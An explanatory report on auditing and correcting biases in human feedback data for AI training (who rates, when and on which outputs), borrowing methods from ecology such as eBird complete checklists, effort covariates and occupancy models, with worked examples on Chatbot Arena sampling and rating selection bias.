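# Correcting human feedback data for who rates, when and on which outputs, using methods from ecology

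## Why human feedback data resembles volunteer wildlife records

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use human judgments to train those models and check how they behave. A feedback dataset is a collection of these judgments, which can include choices between two answers, labels that mark an answer as harmful, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. Raters, the people who supply the judgments, may be paid or unpaid. They are rarely a cross-section of the public, and they judge some outputs many times and most outputs never.

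Ecologists work with data much like human feedback data. Volunteers send in millions of wildlife sightings, mostly from places they like to visit and at times that suit them. Ecologists have developed statistical methods to separate what lives in a place from what people happened to report there. Whether those methods can help with feedback data depends on how closely the two kinds of data match and where they differ.

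### How judgments become training

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the reward model scores new answers from the language model, and an optimization algorithm trains the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now only one part of what developers call post-training. For mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer, developers can train the model on the result of that check instead. Human comparisons matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

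Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives every output a score s, and the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the answer each rater chose, averaged over the dataset.

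The formula contains no term for the rater. As Lambert explains, it gives each item one latent strength and treats observed choices as a noisy reflection of those strengths. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that if a single stable preference lies behind all the labels, disagreement is just noise, and enough labels will average it away.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, so neither kind should score higher across all users. If the users who prefer short answers submit three times as many ratings, 75% of the recorded choices favor the short answer, and the fitted score difference is about 1.1 instead of zero. Collecting more data in the same way makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

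### Three kinds of feedback

RLHF has traditionally used paid preference labels. *Preference Data*, a chapter by Lambert in the same textbook, describes how developers buy them. A data company recruits the raters, works from a long instruction document and delivers batches weekly, typically over about six weeks. A small contract costs roughly $500,000. Raters often say how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly keep only the choice itself for training.

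Safety labels record something narrower, whether an output does harm or breaks a rule. They often come from specialists. Trained safety annotators produced the dataset used in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models as safety judges. They wrote the prompts and compared answers in five harm categories, including self-harm and misinformation. The annotation platform hid which model had written each answer and shuffled the order. Other projects ask lay people. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings, an average of 25 each, on toxicity and four other dimensions.

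In-product ratings come from people who are using an AI system for their own purposes. They usually rate with a thumbs-down button, though some applications occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. Lambert notes that some companies train on these clicks while others use them only to compare models. Of the three, this is the closest to volunteer wildlife recording, because nobody assigns the task and users decide whether to give feedback and on what.

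### eBird, sightings and complete checklists

The best-known volunteer recording project is eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology launched with the Audubon Society in 2002. *Incorporating circuit theory into a dynamic model for crowd-sourced observations* (2024) reports that eBird users have recorded more than a billion birds, in every country. Coverage is very uneven. In a single week, observers may spend hundreds of hours in one American county and none in many others. Participation is uneven too. *eBird* (Wood, Sullivan and colleagues, 2011), an account by the project's own staff, reports that the most active 10% of users had submitted 90% of the checklists.

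Wood and colleagues also describe an early concern that birders were reporting only two or three highlights from a day out. Ecologists call such records presence-only data, which *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data* defines as locations where people found a species, with no information about where they did not.

In the eBird guide for analysts, a checklist covers one outing, such as a 1 km walk or 15 minutes at a garden feeder. The observer enters the start time, duration, distance and number of people in the party, and states whether the list is complete, meaning that it includes every species they detected and identified. If a complete list doesn't include wood thrush, an analyst can infer that the party did not detect one. If the list is incomplete, the party might have detected a wood thrush and not recorded it. Even a complete list can't prove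 that the species was absent, because a thrush may have been present but silent.

To encourage observers to submit complete checklists, the eBird team built bar charts that show when each species occurs in a region and work best when the lists are complete. Ecologists now test and rely on complete checklists as one of the remedies for bias in volunteer records.

Feedback datasets mostly resemble wildlife records that list only the highlights of an outing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that the datasets available to outside analysts typically hold a prompt, two candidate responses and a label. They usually don't include how long the rater spent or whether they read both answers to the end. Thumbs-down clicks are close to pure presence-only data (sightings with no record of absences), because a user who clicks nothing may be content, in a hurry, or unaware that the answer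 was wrong.

### Four filters between the world and the record

*A framework for contextualizing social-ecological biases in contributory science data* (Carlen, Estien and colleagues, 2024) describes four filters that narrow the set of species living in an area to the set that people report. Each filter has a plausible counterpart in feedback data.

The participation filter concerns who takes part and which places they can reach. In St. Louis, Missouri, records on eBird and on iNaturalist (a similar platform that covers all wildlife) cluster in the wealthier, whiter south of the city. Carlen and colleagues observe that population density, tree cover and green space are all fairly even across St. Louis, and that wildlife also lives in the north, so the gap reflects who takes part more than where the animals are. For feedback, participation means who becomes a rater, either because a contractor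 hires them or because they are willing to click.

Detectability is how easily observers can notice something. Volunteers under-record nocturnal and timid animals, as well as salamanders, which spend much of their time under rocks and logs. Some errors in AI outputs are also hard to notice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data.

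The sampling filter covers the circumstances in which people choose to record. They log birds while relaxing in a park but not while commuting through grey streets. In feedback, the equivalent filter affects which prompts get a rating and when. Lambert mentions an example built into the collection process, in which developers normally collect a preference only on the last turn of a multi-turn conversation.

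Carlen and colleagues use the term "preference filter" for people's tendency to report colorful or rare species and skip dull ones and pests. This is unrelated to preferring answer A to answer B. The tendency varies with culture. For example, much of the world regards black rats as vermin, while the Charan community at the Karni Mata temple in India regards them as reincarnated kin. The equivalent in feedback data is a user who rates an answer that delighted or annoyed them but does not rate the many adequate ones.

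The filters can compound one another, and Carlen and colleagues say that the order of the filters doesn't imply a ranking. Together, the filters make up most of the observation process, which is everything that determines whether and how a judgment is recorded, as distinct from the thing judged.

The table lists proposed feedback equivalents for the basic units of a wildlife survey. These equivalents suit safety labels best.

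| Wildlife survey | Feedback data | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One AI output, together with its prompt | Outputs have no natural map; the analyst has to choose a measure of similarity |
| Visit | One judgment of that output | Many outputs get a single judgment or none |
| Observer | Rater | Paid raters follow instructions, ordinary users do not |
| Species | A property the output may have, such as a type of harm | "Better than the other answer" is not something present or absent |
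| Effort | Time spent, share of the text read, facts checked | Public datasets seldom record it |

### What an estimate describes, and what the data can settle

Any correction needs a target population, meaning the people, prompts, outputs and period that the estimate should describe. In *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, Boyd, Stewart and Pescott (2024) set out to estimate the share of Great Britain's 1 km grid squares where heather grew, first for 1987 to 1999 and then for 2010 to 2019. A feedback equivalent would be the share of a chatbot's answers to American adults' medical questions in one month that contain dangerous advice.

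Selection is the process that determines which members of that population enter the data. It causes bias when the chance of entering the data is correlated with the quantity being estimated, and the bias can go in either direction. Boyd and colleagues explain that naturalists seek out sites where they expect interesting species, which inflates estimates of how common those species are. Naturalists also favor built-up areas that are easy to reach but have poor habitat, which lowers the estimates.

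Selection is ignorable if, once the analyst accounts for the recorded variables, whether an answer enters the data does not depend on what the answer is. For example, weekend users of a chatbot might rate more often and more kindly, but if satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often within each day, adjusting for the day of the week removes the bias. Selection is non-ignorable if it still depends on the unknown answer after accounting for the recorded variables, as when angry users rate more often than other users who look identical in the logs. *A hidden Markov model to identify and adjust for selection bias* gives the survey version, in which people with strong opinions are more likely to respond. Boyd and colleagues consider the ignorable case (statisticians say "missing at random") a bold assumption that probably fails in practice, because analysts seldom have data on every variable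 that matters. They expect adjustment to reduce bias but not remove it.

A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value under the stated assumptions. Suppose a chatbot's users send 50 thumbs-down clicks on 10,000 answers, at most one per answer and never on a good answer. There may be 100 bad answers of which users report half, or 1,000 of which they report one in twenty, and the clicks fit both possibilities equally well. Ecologists face the same problem with wildlife sightings. *OCELOT* (2026), a model of where species live, treats sightings as a mixture of how suitable a place is for a species and how much effort observers spend there, which is unknown. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, conclude that presence-only records cannot yield the absolute probability that a species is present unless the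 analyst adds an assumption. More clicks of the same kind would not solve the chatbot company's problem either. It needs different information, such as several independent judgments of the same answers.

### Where the analogy breaks

Whether a wood thrush is in a wood doesn't depend on what birders believe, but how good an answer is may depend on who is judging it. If one user wants detail and another finds the same answer long-winded, it may be that neither is mistaken.

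How much this matters depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence about some fact, and settling what a system should output, with authority of their own as representatives of the public. The comparison with wildlife records fits the evidence role well, because a rater can miss a fact as a volunteer can miss a bird. It also fits the extension role, where a rater can miss what the designers' verdict would be. It fits the authority role badly, because the rater's verdict is itself what the developer wants to learn. The remaining statistical problem in that role is whose verdicts the dataset leaves out.

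Unlike correcting a bird record, correcting a preference might override the person who gave it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how biased each judgment is likely to be, and acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a model decides what people truly prefer despite their explicit answer.

A label also may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often construct an answer on the spot from contextual cues. Working with two real feedback datasets, they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict can therefore depend on whose ratings are counted, though this result does not establish which verdict was right.

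The analogy also fails because a reward model fitted to this month's ratings changes the answers that people rate next month, whereas filling in a checklist does not change next spring's birds. Developers plan for this change. Lambert reports a common working assumption that preference data should come from the current family of models, and cites the 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends repeated collection, since a newly trained model produces unusual outputs.

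Training can therefore widen a gap in the observation process. If raters overlook fluent mistakes, training rewards those mistakes, and the next batch may contain more of the outputs that raters judge least accurately. A correction that worked on the old batch may not work on the new one.

### Existing work

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply the main ecological methods, such as effort covariates, occupancy models and spatial thinning, by name to human feedback on AI outputs. Effort covariates are recorded variables, such as time spent, that help explain why some observers detect more than others. Occupancy models estimate separately whether a species is present and whether observers detect it. Spatial thinning removes records that lie too close together.

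Some related work borrows methods from ecology. Capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists, is now used in AI auditing. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses it to estimate how many actions by AI agents went unlogged, and cites two earlier applications. One estimated how complete a language model's security audit was. The other used language models as judges to count label errors, but its intervals, though valid, were too wide to improve on a raw count, so a borrowed method may not help right away. Two other papers use ecologists' estimators for unseen species. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many distinct meanings a model's answers could take, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of a system's working environment lacks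 adequate data. None of this work studies human judgments of AI outputs.

Ecologists also use methods from AI. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (2026), for example, applies occupancy modeling to wildlife surveys that use AI. *Playing the Data* treats volunteer science games as a source of human feedback for training, but does not address who plays them.

The closest established argument comes from survey research. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024) urges AI developers to learn from the science of data collection when they gather training data, including human feedback. Ecologists and survey researchers both use weighting, and it has already been tried on real preference data. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* reweights the data before training to better represent the American public, and reports that the benefit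 varies with the dataset.

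## Auditing who rated, when, and on which outputs

Before correcting a feedback dataset, an analyst has to find out how its make-up differs from the target population. Developers and outside researchers have published some of the necessary figures, which show that even a well-known dataset can be quite uneven.

### Who rated

OpenAI hired 40 contractors to give feedback for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024). Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey, which OpenAI published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Among the respondents, 53% described themselves as Southeast Asian and 32% as white; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89% had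 a university degree. Each respondent counts for about five percentage points, and the labelers who didn't reply may have differed from those who did.

Recruitment helped produce this mix. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. It also set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement in screening tests. This kind of screening makes labels more consistent but removes people whose judgments differ, so agreement among the labelers who passed is weak evidence of agreement among the public.

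The mix of labelers can also change between projects at the same company. The 21 labelers OpenAI surveyed for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be white and American than those in the 2022 project. An analyst who pooled the two projects and saw ratings shift between 2020 and 2022 could not tell whether preferences had changed or OpenAI had hired different people.

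A few people may also produce most of the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The pay scheme probably contributed to this concentration. Anthropic found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on a platform that paid by the hour, but workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of the datasets.

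Ecologists have a simple measure for this kind of concentration, the inverse Simpson index, which they normally apply to species. For raters it would be

effective number of raters = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of all ratings that rater i supplied. If 20 people each supplied 4% of a dataset and a large crowd supplied the other 20%, the result would be about 31, however many people were in the crowd. If some of the 20 did more than others, it would be lower still.

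Newer projects often recruit more widely, but the 2025 study of toxicity ratings drew its more than one thousand participants only from the United States and Germany. They gave an average of 25 ratings each. To check whether a small group gave most of the ratings, an auditor needs more than that average: an anonymous identifier for each rater.

### When they rated

Dates matter partly because the task can change. OpenAI revised its InstructGPT instructions during the project. Labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A vote for the "better" answer therefore meant something different in the two phases, so an auditor needs to know which instructions each rater was following.

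The prompts people submit can also change over time. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, lets anyone submit a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking that the AI industry and the press follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. Because of these changes, a score that pools votes from all these months does not represent the users of any single month.

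Date and model version tend to change together because developers usually collect ratings on their newest models. If satisfaction rises after a release, an auditor can't tell from dates alone whether the new model is better or the people who rushed to try it are easier to please.

The effect of answer order within a task is easier to check. If the software randomly decides which answer appears first, the first answer should win about half the time. In 10,000 comparisons without ties, chance would rarely move that share by more than one percentage point, so a 54% win rate for first answers would suggest a position effect. This test requires the dataset to record the order of the answers. Recording each comparison's place in the rater's session is also useful, since tired raters may judge differently.

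### Which outputs they saw

On Chatbot Arena, the software chooses which models answer each prompt. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues define a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's comparisons that include it. Between January and March 2025, the highest daily rate for any Google or OpenAI model was 34%, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. These figures probably overstate the usual gap because they are peaks drawn from only about 5,800 comparisons, or roughly 65 a day. Shares of all Arena data are a better guide. The team estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. The version of the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has the same figures for OpenAI and Google.

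LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and criticized a figure of 8.8% for leaving out models such as Meta's Llama. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models only, and adding their 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several members of the research team work at Cohere, which competes on it.

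The platform sets the probability that each model appears, so an analyst who knows those probabilities can allow for them. For an audit, whether anyone recorded this policy therefore matters more than whether it was fair. Analysts have no such record for thumbs-down clicks, because nobody sets the probability that an annoyed user will click.

If the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, showing a model less often makes its score less precise but doesn't push it up or down. Scores can become misleading, however, when sampling and prompts change together. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 comparisons were mostly on the first task, and the next 1,000 shifted toward the second. Withdrawing D halfway through changed the ranking of the models, because D's record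 reflected only the earlier mix of tasks.

On the real site, the same team found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena said it would mark retired models explicitly.

Withdrawals can cause a more basic failure by leaving two groups of models with no comparisons between them. An analyst could then add ten points to every score in one group and fit the votes equally well, so the gap between the groups is not identifiable. An auditor can check for this by drawing a line between every pair of models that raters have compared and seeing whether the lines connect all the models.

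Some ratings also go unpublished. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before it released Llama 4. If a company publishes only the best of several noisy scores, that score will on average be too high. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain fades as new votes arrive. But a company that picks its best score is exploiting that noise, so the disagreement is about the size of the gain. An auditor should ask for the ratings of withdrawn models as well as published ones.

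### An audit procedure

Ecologists have tools for this kind of check, but Culina, Foster and colleagues, in *Elevating the importance of Risk of Bias assessment for ecology and evolution*, describe formal assessment of bias as rare in their field. Boyd, Powney and colleagues (2022), in *ROBITT*, adapted the idea from medicine for studies of how wildlife changes over time. The first four of their tool's 17 questions establish the target population, the purpose of the estimate and where the data came from. The rest deal mainly with geography, environment and species. For each of these, researchers state whether the data cover the whole range evenly, whether coverage has changed over time, and what they will do about any problem. Applying the tool to human feedback is a proposal, but the questions carry over easily.

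An auditor would first define the target population, for example all replies that a chatbot gave to adult users in March, and the level of detail the estimate needs. The auditor would then count ratings by rater group, topic, type of output and period, and compare the counts with the same breakdown of the target population. A company can do this more precisely than an ecologist can, because its logs also contain the replies that nobody rated. It may know much less about the people than about the replies, and might need a user survey or census figures for the breakdown by rater group.

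The table shows part of such an audit, with invented numbers.

| Topic and language | Share of all replies | Share of ratings | Ratings relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, English | 30% | 54% | 1.8 |
| Coding, other languages | 10% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Health, English | 15% | 9% | 0.6 |
| Health, other languages | 10% | 0% | Empty |
| Other topics, English | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Other topics, other languages | 15% | 6% | 0.4 |

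The worst problem is that nobody rated a health answer in a language other than English, which only a breakdown by topic and language together shows. In separate totals, health questions make up 9% of the ratings and languages other than English make up 12%, so both look thin but usable. The auditor should mark the combined cell as empty, because weighting can't correct a cell with no ratings.

Some cells are empty by design. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so its votes can't show how well a model handles longer documents.

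Finer breakdowns reveal more gaps but leave fewer ratings in each cell. Five rater groups, ten topics, four output types and twelve months make 2,400 cells, so 10,000 ratings would average about four per cell. Where data are scarce, Boyd and colleagues suggest using broader time periods or narrowing the target population. An auditor of the chatbot in the table could limit the estimate to health answers in English and state that limit in both the headline and the methods section.

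Software can speed up an initial audit. Boyd, Powney and colleagues (2021) describe *occAssess*, a package of seven checks for wildlife records, and try it on South American bats and hoverflies recorded between 1950 and 2019. Each check could plausibly be adapted to feedback data, though the versions below are all proposals.

| Check on wildlife records | Proposed check on feedback |
|---|---|
| Number of records in each period | Ratings per week and model version |
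| Number of species recorded | Number of harm types that raters flagged |
| Share of records identified to species | Share of ratings with a specific reason attached |
| Whether rare species are over-represented | Whether unusual outputs get more ratings than their share of the logs would predict |
| Which places observers covered in each period | Which topics raters covered in each period |
| Whether records cluster more than random points | Whether rated prompts cluster more than a random draw from the logs |
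| Coverage of climates and other conditions | Coverage of prompt length, difficulty and language |

The clustering check divides the average distance from each record to its nearest neighbor by the same average for simulated random points. A result below 1 means that the records are clustered. For feedback, an analyst could measure distance with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. The feedback has to be compared with the logs instead of random points, because users' questions are already clustered. For example, in 197,217 Arena conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20%.

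The package does not determine whether data are good enough. Boyd and colleagues left that out deliberately because it depends on the question and on how the analyst plans to handle the bias.

### Testing whether the gaps matter

An uneven dataset may still train a good model. Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues tested this in *DivShift* with about 7.3 million iNaturalist photographs of plants from western North America. They split the photographs by suspected biases, for example into those from casual observers (fewer than 50 verified records) and those from engaged observers (more than 1,000). They trained an image classifier on one part, then compared its accuracy on held-back photographs from that part with its accuracy on photographs from the other part.

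| Trained on | Tested on | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | Land heavily modified by people | −35.3 |
| Land heavily modified by people | Wilderness | −11.3 |
| City Nature Challenge, an annual recording event | Rest of the year | −17.9 |
| Rest of the year | City Nature Challenge | +1.9 |
| Casual observers | Engaged observers | −23.1 |
| Engaged observers | Casual observers | +4.9 |
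| California | Baja California Sur | −39.9 |

A classifier trained on engaged observers' photographs did slightly better on casual observers' photographs than on engaged observers', but one trained on casual observers' photographs did 23 points worse on engaged observers' photographs than on casual observers'. Capping each species at 300 training images to even out the data raised average recall (the share of a species' photographs that the classifier identified correctly) from 24.7% to 26.6% for rare species but lowered it from 70.9% to 55.0% for frequent ones.

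Sierra and colleagues also measured how much the mix of species differed between the parts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In every split, accuracy fell by less than this difference, which they found encouraging. The comparison is loose because the two are different quantities, even if both can range from 0 to 1. The team attributes the engaged observers' advantage to better photographs, but that group also supplied about three times as many images, which may explain part of it.

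A developer could split feedback the same way, training one reward model on ratings from the busiest raters and another on everyone else's, then testing each on both sets. The parts should be equal in size, and no prompt should appear in both training and test data. This too is a proposal, and the results would be harder to interpret than those for plants, since a reward model may fail on another group's ratings because the groups have different tastes. For the same reason, it would be risky to copy the team's suggestion that modelers consider discarding records from people with fewer than 50 observations. Doing the same with in-product feedback could remove the views of most users.

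The closest experiment with chatbot data examined prompts and answers rather than raters. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On 500 Arena-style prompts, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Adding Arena data did not improve their scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge had decided the wins, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

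### Why an audit cannot rule out bias

All these checks compare recorded characteristics, so they can miss non-ignorable selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the damage that selection does to an average:

average of the recorded answers − average of all answers = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the number of recorded answers. σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. ρ is the correlation, also across the whole population, between an answer's value and whether it is recorded. If the two are unrelated, ρ is close to zero.

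The formula follows from simple algebra. Let R equal 1 for a recorded answer and 0 for any other. The error is the covariance between R and the answers, divided by the recorded share n/N. Writing the covariance as ρ times the two standard deviations gives the formula. It holds however people decide to respond, but it assumes the recorded answers are correct, so a rater who overlooks a harmful passage adds a separate error.

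A hypothetical chatbot gives 1,000,000 replies, half of which satisfy the user. If 0.5% of satisfied users and 1.5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the company receives 2,500 positive and 7,500 negative ratings. Measured satisfaction is 25%, but the true figure is 50%. Here σ is 0.5 and √((N − n)/n) is about 9.95, so ρ is about −0.05, which is a tiny correlation by most standards.

It is enough to make the 10,000 ratings about as accurate as a random sample of four, which would typically miss the true figure by about 25 percentage points, as the company's estimate did. Yet the usual 95% margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be less than one point either way. Meng warns that more data makes us surer of such wrong answers. If both groups rated ten times as often, the company would have 100,000 ratings and an even smaller margin of error, but its estimate would still be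 25%.

Meng found the same pattern in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or roughly 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

The company cannot calculate ρ from its ratings, because the data include only people who responded. The same 2,500 positive and 7,500 negative ratings would arrive if only 25% of replies were satisfactory and 1% of each group left a rating, but then ρ would be zero and the measured figure would be right. The two cases could also match in every topic, language and week, so an audit table would look the same for both. An audit can therefore reveal gaps in coverage but can't show that bias is absent. Boyd and colleagues similarly argue that only a complete census or good random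 samples could reveal the true extent of bias in wildlife records.

The company can show how far its estimate depends on the unknown response rates. Suppose 25% of ratings are positive. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones, 40% of replies were satisfactory. If they are three times as likely, the figure is 50%, and at five times it is 62.5%.

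## Recording and modelling the effort behind each rating

Two raters may label the same answer differently because one read it closely and the other skimmed it. Ecologists handle the equivalent problem by recording how observers made each observation and adding these details to the model as effort covariates, alongside variables that describe the place. They then predict what observers would report in each place if they all made the same effort.

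Kelling, Johnston and colleagues (2015), in *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?*, give a typical example. For each eBird checklist, their model predicts whether the observer reported a given species:

log-odds of a report = baseline + effort terms + habitat terms

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. The effort terms include the observer's skill and the details of the outing that the observer enters on the checklist. The habitat terms include land cover, location and day of the year.

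To map a species, the analyst gives every place the same effort values and lets only the habitat vary. In *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data*, Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues (2021) set these values for an average eBird participant walking 1 km in one hour on June 15, at the best time of day to detect the species. The map then shows the share of such outings that would record the species. That share still depends on detection probability, so it is not the share of places where the species lives.

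### What helped most with eBird data

Johnston and colleagues tested how much each step improves the predictions. They used checklists from May 15 to June 30, 2018, in the coastal plain of the southeastern United States. They studied the wood thrush, which sings a distinctive song by day, and the chuck-will's-widow, which is camouflaged and calls loudly at night. They prepared the data in seven ways.

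| Model | Data and method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Detections only |
| 2 | Incomplete checklists only |
| 3 | All checklists, unprocessed |
| 4 | Complete checklists only |
| 5 | Complete checklists, thinned so that heavily visited places count for less |
| 6 | As in model 5, keeping only outings within a standard range of effort |
| 7 | The same checklists as model 6, plus five effort covariates |

The covariates were start time, duration, distance, number of observers, and whether they traveled or stood still. The team fitted each model 25 times, each time to a random 75% of the data. They tested the predictions on a set of 2017 eBird checklists with equal numbers of detections and non-detections, and on the 2018 Breeding Bird Survey, in which observers make three-minute counts at planned stops.

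Model 7 performed best for both species, with both test sets and on most measures of accuracy. For wood thrush, the largest gain came from complete checklists. Predictions were much worse with detections alone or incomplete checklists alone, while models 3 to 6 were about equally good. Model 3 included both complete and incomplete checklists, so the gain came from adding the complete ones rather than discarding the incomplete ones. Thinning made little difference. For chuck-will's-widow, the effort covariates helped most, probably because the start time largely determines whether an observer could hear the bird.

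The team also compared models 3 and 7 for wood thrush on smaller samples, down to a tenth of the data. Model 7's advantage shrank as the samples got smaller, perhaps because losing records to filtering matters more in a small dataset, but it never did worse than model 3. The experiment covers only two species in one well-recorded region, and the 2017 checklists came from the same volunteer project as the training data. *Best Practices for Using eBird Data* (Strimas-Mackey, Hochachka and colleagues, 2023) provides code for applying the method elsewhere.

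Each rater's skill is worth including in the model too. Kelling and colleagues estimated how many species each observer would report on an identical one-hour, 1 km walk starting at 7 a.m. on September 1. They added this score to models of 120 species and tested them on held-back checklists. It improved 93% of the models on one measure of accuracy and 88% on another. A developer could score safety raters on outputs that specialists had already checked. The score couldn't be a simple count of flags, because a rater who flagged everything would score highest. eBird reviewers limit the equivalent problem by questioning unlikely sightings.

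### What a feedback log should contain

Applying this method to human feedback is a proposal, and it would require a more detailed log than most datasets include.

| What to record | What it would help with |
|---|---|
| Every output shown, including those left unrated | Finding where someone could have given a rating but didn't |
| Time spent and share of each answer read | Distinguishing reading from skimming |
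| Position in the session, and breaks | Detecting warm-up and fatigue |
| Version of the instructions | Separating new rules from new preferences |
| Interface, including answer order and question layout | Measuring effects of the screen on the label |
| An anonymous rater identifier, expertise and languages | Comparing raters with each other and with their own earlier work |
| Why this rater received this item | Checking whether assignment depended on difficulty |

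Datasets often lack rater identifiers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two of the four datasets it examined could not be used to analyse differences between raters, because their creators had discarded the raters' identities.

A list of every output shown is not a complete checklist, because a missing click doesn't mean the user found no mistake. A complete checklist for safety labels would have raters mark each harm they find on a fixed list and confirm that they looked for the others. An unmarked harm would then count as a non-detection. A chatbot company could get some complete records by occasionally asking users to judge every reply in a short conversation.

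### A model for safety flags

The bird model carries over most directly to safety labels. For rater r and output i:

log-odds of a flag = α + β × contentᵢ + γ × effortᵣᵢ + uᵣ

Here α is a baseline, β measures the effect of content such as topic or length, and γ measures the effect of effort. uᵣ accounts for some raters flagging more readily than others. In practice the model would have several content and effort terms, each with its own coefficient.

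Suppose raters typically spend 30 seconds on a travel answer and flag 8% of them, but spend two minutes on a legal answer and flag 12%. Suppose also that, within each topic, every doubling of reading time adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a flag. Travel answers then look safer because raters spend less time on them. If raters spent two minutes on each travel answer, which is two doublings of 30 seconds, the predicted flag rate would rise to about 19%, well above the 12% for legal answers.

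This assumes that extra time causes raters to find more, but they may also slow down because an answer is difficult. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked reading on 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three raters per pair. Raters had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal it, which made reading less natural but showed where they spent their time. Raters who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed, though both groups read about the same share of the words. Slow reading may therefore indicate a hard choice more than careful work.

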